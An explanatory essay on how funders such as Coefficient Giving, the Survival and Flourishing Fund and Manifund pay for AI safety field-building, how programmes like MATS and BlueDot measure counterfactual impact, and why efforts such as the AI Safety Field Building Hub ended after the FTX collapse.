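# Can funders be persuaded to expand AI safety field-building after earlier efforts failed to show results?

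## What is AI safety field-building, and who pays for it?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that escape human control. Field-building brings people into AI safety, trains them or connects them with one another. Some funders call it capacity-building or community-building. Direct work, by contrast, is research, policy or engineering on the problem itself. For example, a researcher who tests language models for deceptive behaviour does direct work, while someone who runs the summer programme that trained the researcher does field-building.

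Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its standing call for field-building proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers courses, fellowships, events, local groups, co-working spaces, podcasts and career advice. Coefficient is unlikely to pay for an academic lab's general research under this call, but it may pay for a workshop the lab hosts.

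The field is small. Counts of staff at AI safety organisations came to about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Of the 1,100, roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a reader extrapolated from that growth to about 1,400 people. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, because the earlier counts missed academics who do relevant work and safety staff at AI companies.

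### The programmes, in the order a newcomer might meet them

A university student may get started in AI safety through a student group. In a post arguing for field-building, Asya, a grantmaker on Coefficient's field-building team, describes Harvard's group, which has run a reading group and retreats where students meet working researchers. The organisation Kairos gives such groups advice and money.

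An introductory course might come next. BlueDot Impact teaches technical AI safety and AI governance online, and had trained more than 4,500 people when Coefficient Giving published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Workshops are shorter, more intense and usually in person. ML4Good, for example, runs AI safety bootcamps in various parts of the world. Asya speculates that spending a few days with people at the same career stage leads participants to seriously consider changing jobs, an idea that had remained abstract when they read about it online.

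People who want to do research can then apply for a mentored fellowship. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which brings early-career researchers to Berkeley, California, and pairs each with an experienced mentor. Kairos runs a remote equivalent, SPAR. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, houses several AI safety organisations and independent researchers, and runs its own fellowships and workshops. 80,000 Hours advises people at any stage on how to move into the field and keeps a job board.

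One person may pass through several of these. Adam, whose career Asya recounts, joined the Harvard reading group in college and met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He then applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and has worked there since. The people who ran the reading group, the retreat and the fellowship could each count him as a success.

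Funders would like to know each programme's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is much harder to find out than where people ended up. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, but some of them would surely have found such jobs anyway. A Coefficient career grant and a fellowship at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, helped one grantmaker whom Asya quotes. This person would "probably" have reached the field without them, but much more slowly. In a case like that, the programmes brought someone into the field sooner, and a funder who credited them with the whole career would overstate their impact.

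### The multiplier argument

The usual case for funding field-building is the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher takes a few hours away from research to persuade an equally talented friend to take up the work for life. If the friend agrees, the field loses only a few hours of research and gains a whole career, and the researcher's lifetime contribution nearly doubles.

Field-building is worth someone's time if it adds more to the field than the direct work it replaces. Suppose someone spends a fraction *f* of their career on field-building, and *n* is the expected number of people who enter the field only because of it. If each recruit's career is worth *q* times what the field-builder's own career in direct work would have been worth, the effort is worthwhile when *n* × *q* > *f*. A researcher who gives up one year in forty (*f* = 1/40) needs a better than one-in-forty chance of recruiting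 someone whose career is as valuable as their own. Someone who gives up research entirely (*f* = 1) needs to recruit people whose careers are together worth more than their own would have been.

So the argument depends on how good the researcher's forgone direct work would have been, and on how easily anyone can change another person's career. If an outstanding researcher can only recruit people a tenth as productive, *q* is 0.1 and the researcher needs ten times as many recruits. If people mostly choose their careers for reasons that no programme affects, *n* stays close to zero however good the recruits are.

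Asya is more confident about the second premise than the first. The evidence for it includes a 2023 survey in which 60% of respondents, unprompted, listed among the four biggest influences on their careers a programme or organisation that Coefficient's field-building team was funding. On the first premise, Asya admits to having no rigorous method of comparison, and notes that direct work also recruits people by showing that there is something worth doing. In 2021, when Asya split the working week between technical grants and field-building grants, the field-building side seemed several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. Asya thinks opportunities in technical work have improved a lot since then. Asya's job is to fund field-building, and the post was written to attract people to it. Few people have seen as many grants of both kinds, so these impressions are useful evidence, but they aren't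 conclusive.

### Who pays, and who decides

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the most recent figures on philanthropic funding, as of 1 November 2026, and the table below uses them. Many of the figures are estimates, and they cover all AI safety giving because few funders publish a separate figure for field-building.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who takes the decisions |
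|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Full-time staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Staff; no way to apply for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Staff, mostly by advising large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Staff, mostly through their own research |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Staff; no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Temporary recommenders, then the donors |
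| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Part-time evaluators, then the donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | About one full-time person |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Individual regrantors and donors |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Part-time managers until August 2026, then a full-time head |

With the three smaller funders that Manifund also lists, the total is roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of that money is counted twice, because funders give to one another.

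Trace, a database of grants that Manifund launched in August 2026, records AI safety funding going back to 2003. It listed $2.8 billion when *Announcing Trace* (2026) was published and $3.5 billion, across more than 4,900 grants, by November. Manifund warns that it guessed at the giving of funders who don't report any, and that AI did most of the sorting by cause. Coefficient Giving estimated climate philanthropy in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about twenty times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. Governments also fund the field, and according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, their funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

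Coefficient is much larger than the other funders, so how it works matters most to anyone running a field-building project. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Its field-building team has 11 staff, about a third of its capacity for making AI grants, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages another of its AI teams, describes three sources of grants: proposals from outside, renewals for existing grantees, and projects that staff think up themselves. In the third, called active grantmaking, a funder identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits a founder. Muehlhauser's colleagues have shifted towards active grantmaking, although it takes far more staff time per dollar.

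Coefficient Giving now approves grants quickly. A typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient expects to decide on most field-building proposals from its open call within three months.

A proposal also has to clear the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. The bar depends on what else the money could do, so a worthwhile project can still fall below it. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", as it prioritizes its most important bets. Bars also differ between funders. In 2025 Coefficient thought it could typically point outside donors to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures was spending in the area. Good Ventures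 declines some kinds of project, and some grantees, especially in policy, need money from several sources to be credible.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also some of Moskovitz's. It has no permanent grantmakers of the kind Coefficient has. Each round, it appoints a temporary panel of recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, who investigate the applicants over a month or two. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the procedure, which is called the "S-Process". Each recommender draws up a marginal utility function for every application, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommenders adjust their curves after discussion, while the donor draws up similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender. Software then lets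 everyone simulate many ways of dividing the money, and the donor makes the final changes. Because there is no majority vote, an applicant can do well with one enthusiastic recommender and several indifferent ones.

Oliver Habryka, a programmer and fund manager, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses the same method for a larger group of donors and aims to run a grant round every month. As of 1 November, it had not published a list of grants from its first round.

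People seeking smaller grants used to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, a grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that studies how to do the most good. From 2017 on, the fund made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. Its managers deliberately worked part-time and spent most of their hours running organisations or doing research, on the theory that people close to the work judge it better than full-time grantmakers do. They closed the fund in August 2026. A departing manager gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026): other funders had set up large programmes, the managers had other valuable things to do, and the grants they found most exciting were often legally awkward for the host charity.

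They chose not to hand the name to a new team. According to the same post, the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and new managers under the old name would start with a reputation they hadn't earned. Donors use a grantmaker's past results to predict its future ones, much as grantmakers do with applicants. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, therefore starts without a track record. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million in seed money, and it accepts applications from anyone at any time, typically for less than $150,000. EA Funds has asked donors to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports, and promised the first one before the end of 2026.

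Manifund spreads its decisions more widely still. It uses regranting, in which donors give money to people who know the field, and each regrantor spends a budget as they judge best. By mid-2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* showed 22 regrantors and 331 grants totalling $5.1 million. Regranting appeals because it is fast. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that got its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient has given $160 million.

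Some newer donors have appeared. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to give on a large scale but had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, with open applications for individuals and young organisations. BlueDot now makes grants as well as teaching, and that same month it took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. But according to the July 2026 edition of the funder bulletin, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

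The money also comes from fewer sources than the table suggests. Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient's money, gave $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round, and is one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons. BlueDot's own funding includes a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient. A field-builder whom Coefficient turns down can ask other funders to judge the project, but much of the money those funders give out also comes from Moskovitz.

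## How do funders measure whether field-building worked?

To judge a course by its counterfactual impact, a funder needs to know what share of participants now work in AI safety and what share would work there if nobody had run the course. A funder can estimate the first number in a few days from a list of participants and their LinkedIn profiles, but can't observe the second. Funders and programmes have asked people what influenced them, used only the first number, or built models that use guesses for the second. In 2022, the largest funder decided to spend less time on the question.

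### Asking people in the field how they got there

Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes two surveys that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran in 2020 and 2023. Each reached a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team wanted to evaluate its own grants and to find out whether field-building in general was worth funding.

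In 2023, 329 people responded. When asked an open question about the four most important influences on their career path, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. Other answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity".

| Influence named in the top four (2023) | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
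| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher | 11% | 37 |
| LessWrong, an online forum | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online course that grew into BlueDot | 2% | 5 |

Because the question was open-ended, these answers are better evidence than ticks on a list of grantees would be. Asya still warns that the sample may not represent the field. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, which would know the people they had helped. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought Open Philanthropy's grantees to mind. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the percentages above are uncorrected. They mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

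Another problem is that the survey sampled people already in or near the field. A student who spent two years in a university group and then went into banking would not be in the sample. The 25% for university groups could therefore come from groups that redirect one member in ten or one in five hundred, so a funder can't use it to calculate a success rate or a cost.

The survey is also a poor guide to the programmes that now receive the most money. Asya lists MATS, Constellation and BlueDot among the team's biggest grantees, but only six respondents named MATS. MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22 and had few alumni by 2023, so the low count isn't evidence against it. Still, the best survey evidence supports student groups and career advice, and the case for large mentored fellowships needs other evidence.

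### Counting where alumni went

The evidence on MATS comes mainly from alumni outcomes. In August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni, and 75% of those who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. One in ten had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active. Earlier that year, MATS reported a figure of 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. The newer figure includes another year of graduates, who have had less time to find work, so the fall doesn't show that the programme got worse.

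Percentages like these depend on who answers and on what counts as working in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 replied, or 46%. Of these, 78% worked in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. This includes the 49% who had jobs or internships and the 29% who were doing research independently. About 85 alumni didn't reply. If none of them worked in alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share is probably below 78%, because people whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer an alumni survey. An unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, treats the answers as an upper bound for this reason.

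MATS has also asked participants what they would have done without the program. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside the field. Participants could give several answers. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. It would help to know how many said "probably".

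The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have attended without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, calls this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Thomas-Walters argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have got into alignment research anyway. That worry is reasonable, but the 30% is weak evidence for it, because these alumni would have given up the stipend and kept the mentor and the colleagues, which alumni rated as the most valuable parts of the programme.

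### The price of one more researcher

To compare programmes, a funder can turn the two shares into a price. Suppose a programme costs *C* and has *N* participants. A share *p₁* of them later work in the field, and a share *p₀* would have done so anyway. Then

cost per added person = *C* / (*N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*))

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports how many participants went on to work on AI safety. BlueDot received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in all. From CVs and application forms, it judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It later searched for participants online and, in January 2024, surveyed them. It identified 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

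BlueDot then reviewed those 105 people's applications. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot compared the 20's original plans with what they went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course, although in its summary it claims this for all 20.

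| Who counts as a result of the course | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now working in the field | 123 | £1,220 |
| The same, minus those already there at the start | 105 | £1,430 |
| Those who, in BlueDot's judgement, would not otherwise be there | 20 | £7,520 |

The cost per person is about six times higher on the last count than on the first. BlueDot estimated the 20 itself rather than counting alumni who credited the course with their careers. Application forms don't reliably show what people would have done without the course. Some of the 85 might never have acted on their tentative plans, and some of the 20 might have come across AI safety anyway in 2023, when chatbots had put it in the news.

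In the formula, *p₁* was 36%, and BlueDot's estimate implies that *p₀* was 30%. Nobody can observe *p₀*, however. Each added person cost about £4,900 if it was 27%, and about £14,900, three times as much, if it was 33%.

The formula also leaves out any time the course saved the other 85, who BlueDot thinks found good roles sooner because of it. If it saved each of them six months, and each of the 20 stays in the field for ten years, the course added about 43 years of work through the 85 and 200 through the 20. If it saved each of the 85 two years, it added 170 years through them, nearly as much as through the 20. The £440 cost, meanwhile, excludes the participants' own time and whatever other programmes spent on them afterwards.

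In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, published a more ambitious set of models. A head count treats every recruit alike, so Center for AI Safety staff used a unit called the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the expected number of QARYs per participant as

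*s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *g*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 60 years.

Here *s* is the value of this type of researcher relative to a research scientist. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. *a* is ability, *h* is research time, *r* is the topic's relevance, *g* is productivity relative to the person's peak, *d* is the discount for later work, and *k* is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

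In the simplest example, a programme has a budget of $200,000 and ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They would start work in two years and retire in sixty. The programme would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Without discounting, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme yields 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

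In the full model, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field more. Applying this discount to the example lowers the result from 58 QARYs per million dollars to about 3. Someone who expects the most useful research to come later, once researchers have more advanced AI systems to study, would instead give future research more value than present research.

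| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: paying a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

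According to this table, a conference social that cost about $15 a head was 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist to work on safety. The result depends on an assumption by Center for AI Safety staff that the event moved guests' later research slightly towards relevant topics, by about 0.05 to 0.1 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. Multiplied by hundreds of guests and decades of research, that shift comes to 150 years of work. No follow-up survey could detect so small a change, or rule it out.

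The modellers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and wanted the models to support decisions, not settle them. They were also evaluating several of the Center's own programmes. Their unit counts only research, so it gives no value to someone who goes into policy. By September 2025, nearly half the staff of AI safety organisations did non-technical work. Funders can still use the models to see which assumptions a disagreement depends on, but not to find out whether those assumptions are true.

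### The missing comparison group

Programmes could remove some of the guesswork by tracking the applicants they rejected as a comparison group. In 2026, Thomas-Walters checked what 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and ARENA, had published about their results. None had published a comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Only AI Safety Camp had published an outside evaluation in full, which it had commissioned from Arb Research. BlueDot advertised that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role.

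Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got into a programme with those who just missed. Most programmes score applicants and admit those above a threshold. Scores are noisy, so an applicant a point above the threshold is probably much like one a point below, except that only one did the programme. Eighteen months later, the researcher looks up how many in each group work full-time on AI safety. The difference between the groups is an estimate of the programme's effect on applicants near the threshold. Other researchers have used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

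There is some evidence that the scores are noisy. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again in retrospect. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The researcher had initially rated the two who turned out best as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

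The study would be fairly cheap, because programmes already hold the scores and careers are mostly visible online, though applicants might have to consent to this new use of their data. Yet Thomas-Walters found no AI safety programme that had done one. The most similar study, by Fodor and Tidmarsh in 2024, tracked changes over time in people who attended effective altruism conferences and people who didn't, but it did not use the conferences' admissions decisions. After Thomas-Walters's post, a member of ML4Good's staff wrote that the organisation would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

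Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied in the comments, mainly arguing that MATS exists to get strong people into the field quickly and was never meant to be the only way in. Kidd also objected to another commenter's suggestion of admitting applicants by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows, and would not accept weaker ones for the sake of an experiment. That seems right about lotteries, but the near-miss comparison doesn't require changing any admissions decisions. It could even measure whether MATS gets people into the field faster, by comparing how long people in each group took to find their first job in it.

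Kidd added that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and never published the results. So Coefficient may know a good deal more than is public, but other donors can't check its conclusions, and an organisation that wants to imitate MATS can't learn from them.

Sample size is a harder problem. BlueDot estimated that 36% of participants in its 2022 course were in the field, compared with 30% had they not taken it. To detect a difference of that size at the usual standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a study would need about 1,000 people in each group. BlueDot turned down only 108 applicants that year. Thomas-Walters recognises that most programmes are too small to study alone and would prefer to pool them. Pooling would help show whether talent programmes work in general, but not whether any particular one does.

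A programme can therefore be well worth its cost without being able to show it. BlueDot's estimated cost of £7,520 per added person is much less than the $19,200 twelve-week stipend MATS pays each fellow. If the estimate is right, the course was good value, but a study of it alone would probably have found no statistically significant effect.

### Other reasons results are hard to show

Even a large comparison group would leave some problems, one being that a few participants may account for most of the value. The ML4Good staff member wrote that in a cohort of 15, the best three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A comparison of people near the threshold would miss those three. Thomas-Walters answers that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make less difference to them than to people near the threshold. That is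 plausible for getting a job, but less so for founding an organisation.

Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was already doing AI safety research on a small grant before joining MATS in 2023, and might well have stayed in the field regardless. A count of people in the field would therefore show almost no effect from MATS in his case, but he told Asya that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he went on to found, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

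Several programmes can claim credit for Apollo, as they could for Adam's career at Redwood. Besides MATS, Hobbhahn credits the earlier grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, people in the Bay Area who encouraged him, and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all of them, each can truthfully say it wouldn't exist without their help, and adding up these claims would count Apollo several times. A funder who paid for everything could count it once and compare it with the total cost, but still wouldn't know which grant to renew.

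If a fellowship's graduate takes a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the field has gained nobody. Thomas-Walters found no published evidence on how often this happens for any of the 17 programmes. The question matters more as programmes grow. Weronika Żurek, in a review that Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, more than recent estimates of the total number of people working at AI safety organisations. Żurek says the shortage is of senior mentors, experienced operators, field-builders and grantmakers. A graduate who becomes one of those, or starts an organisation that hires others, probably adds more than one who gets a junior research job with many applicants. A placement rate also doesn't account for alumni who go on to make AI more capable.

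Results also arrive late. Kidd says MATS's most important outcomes appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. Asya has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of first getting involved, so the delay needn't be long for an individual. It is longer for an evaluation. BlueDot Impact surveyed its 2022 students in January 2024, after it had rebuilt the course, so the results describe a version it no longer runs. In 2022, it didn't know who was attending or doing the reading; it now tracks both and employs trained teaching fellows.

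Programmes can look for earlier signs of impact, but these may be unreliable. For its March 2024 course, BlueDot Impact used praise from discussion leaders and near-perfect attendance to identify strong participants. Its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* calls these "highly lossy proxies for impact", because BlueDot knew of many high-impact participants whom both measures had missed.

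### From impact per dollar to impact per hour

By 2022, Open Philanthropy's field-building team was spending less time evaluating proposals. It had committed about $17 million in 2019 and about $60 million in 2021. Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) that she used to spend much more time assessing whether each proposal cleared the funding bar. The team had since studied many of its grantees repeatedly, and it learned much less from a fifth evaluation than from the first. Its survey work suggested that grantees were recruiting promising people at a reasonable rate. The money available had also grown quickly, which lowered the bar. Most of the grants the team was considering would clear it comfortably, so more investigation was unlikely to change the decision.

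Zabel concluded that the scarce resource was the time of committed grantmakers and grantees, and began to favour "time-effectiveness" over cost-effectiveness. For some programmes, the team started to estimate how much good work would result per hour of that time instead of per dollar. Zabel compared career advice from 80,000 Hours, which takes a lot of skilled advisers' time, with scholarships, which mostly take money. Zabel expected scholarships to achieve less per dollar but thought they could achieve more per hour.

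Which of two programs looks better can depend on how much a funder values an hour of scarce labour. Suppose an advice service and a scholarship scheme each bring ten people into the field. The service costs $100,000 and takes 500 hours of that labour, while the scheme costs $300,000 and takes 100 hours. The service brings in three times as many people per dollar, but the scheme brings in five times as many per hour. The scheme is the better choice if an hour is worth more than $500. Zabel wanted a conversion rate of this kind but had no reliable one, and treated impact per hour as a rule of thumb.

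The argument depends on money being plentiful, as it was in early 2022 and is again in 2026. It also assumes that grantees were already doing well, and the evidence for that came largely from surveys with the flaws described above. Zabel proposed checking whether growth in the effective altruism and longtermist community picked up within a year or two, and expected to become "a lot more pessimistic" if it didn't. Measuring growth across the whole community avoids double counting, but it can't separate the effect of grants from other causes. For example, the number of people at AI safety organisations nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but ChatGPT also made AI a subject of general conversation in those years.

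Zabel regretted asking grantees for too much information for too long, and not pushing harder for promising bets with little evidence behind them. For the future, Zabel worried about measurability bias, the tendency to favour grants with impressive numbers or credentials. Zabel estimated that the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, so choosing badly would mean doing much less good with the same money. On reflection, the team tended to prefer targeted help for a few exceptional people, but the numbers look better for a programme that reaches thousands. Zabel expected to rely more on metrics and trust as the team grew.

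These concerns are in tension with Thomas-Walters's but don't contradict them. A count of placements with no comparison group is the kind of impressive number that Zabel feared would sway a grantmaker. Kairos recently raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people. Coefficient has noticed that applicants to one of its career programmes track their results very differently, and is considering whether to help set common standards.

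## Which earlier efforts ended without convincing funders?

At least six field-building efforts ended between 2022 and 2025 with a public account of the reasons. A project can end because it had no effect, because it couldn't show the effect it had, or because its funder ran out of money, and a later funder should draw different conclusions in each case.

### The AI Safety Field Building Hub

Vael Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub in late July 2022, with money from the FTX Future Fund, a new philanthropy. The Hub aimed to interest AI researchers in safety, mentor new field-builders and take on projects that others suggested. It closed about six months later, after the Future Fund collapsed.

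The most striking numbers in the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) come from work that Gates did before the Hub existed. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates explained why an advanced AI system might not do what its designers intend, and asked what they thought of the argument. Gates emailed 86 of them in late July, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take new actions in their work.

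Nearly everyone Gates emailed replied, so these figures are much less affected by self-selection than most alumni surveys. Even if the interview changed none of the other 15 interviewees' beliefs, the share whose beliefs changed would still be 43%. But Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, and a new action could be small. Gates wanted to know "how many counterfactual people became interested enough to do AI alignment research", and neither figure measures that.

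The Hub published most of the interview transcripts, along with a statistical analysis of them and an interactive guide to common objections. It also tested a cheaper form of outreach, a five-hour survey in which AI researchers read about AI safety and answered questions. Of the 28 researchers who finished the pilot, eight seemed at least fairly interested in alignment afterwards, and two seemed "actively aggravated". Gates wanted better numbers before expanding the survey. By Gates's own account, the Hub largely failed to mentor newcomers or take on other people's projects, and never did an impact assessment.

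The Hub's record was mixed, but a funder's rejection was not why it closed. Gates planned to apply to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for funding for a narrower successor, probably under the name Arkose, and Arkose was running by December 2023. A funder looking at the Hub's record in early 2023 had reason to try more interviews and to be wary of the survey.

### The FTX collapse and the higher funding bar

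The Future Fund's main source of money was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund launched in February 2022 and by the end of June had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner et al., 2022). About $20 million went to AI and $34 million to effective altruism. Not all of this $54 million was for field-building, but the total is close to the $60 million that Open Philanthropy's field-building team committed in all of 2021.

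The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It typically approved their recommendations within 72 hours, after screening them mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Its staff planned to estimate the grants' cost-effectiveness more thoroughly later in the year.

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" in their resignation letter, which Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes. Some grantees never received money they were counting on. Others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters's reporting (ABI, 2023).

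Projects that had relied on FTX now needed money from Open Philanthropy, which had less to give than a year earlier. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new "longtermist" commitments, its term for grants on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw these grants, gave three reasons for raising the standard for funding: FTX's money was gone, the stock market had fallen (including shares in Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune), and more people and projects were asking for support. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants.

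The pause lasted less than two months. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), also by Karnofsky, explains how it chose the new bar. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the lists, adding some grants from FTX's funders for comparison. The ranking was supposed to reflect which grant Open Philanthropy would choose if it could make only one of any two. A large grant could appear more than once, because the first million dollars might do much more good than the second.

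Karnofsky's team then estimated how much it could spend each year. If a fund starts with capital *K* and earns a real return *r*, it will run out after *n* years if it spends

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

each year. At a 5% return, a fund that spends about 8% of its starting capital every year lasts 20 years, and one that spends about 5.5% lasts 50. Karnofsky did not think the difference was huge and used the two figures as anchors. The team assumed that 30–50% of all Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work.

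Finally, the team divided the ranked list into tiers and worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each one. It decided to fund tier 4 and above, and to fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy granted in those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would pass the new bar. That figure covers biosecurity and direct work on AI as well as field-building, so the share for field-building alone could be quite different.

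Karnofsky stressed that the other 45% of past grants weren't "bad". Open Philanthropy had moved the bar to fit a budget, and used "a heavy dose of intuition" to decide where to put it. It could roughly double its longtermist spending and still have enough capital for 20 years, and it expected that spending to stay flat or rise. It was holding money back because it expected good opportunities to grow faster than its capital over the next few years.

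Under Karnofsky's November post, a commenter called Jakob argued that Open Philanthropy should instead spend much more for a year or so, since FTX's grantees were already at work and people it trusted had vetted them. James Ozden replied that FTX had vetted them against a lower bar. The Future Fund's own figures partly support Ozden. Its staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving much weight to the regrantor's opinion, which leaves about a fifth that depended on trust in the regrantor.

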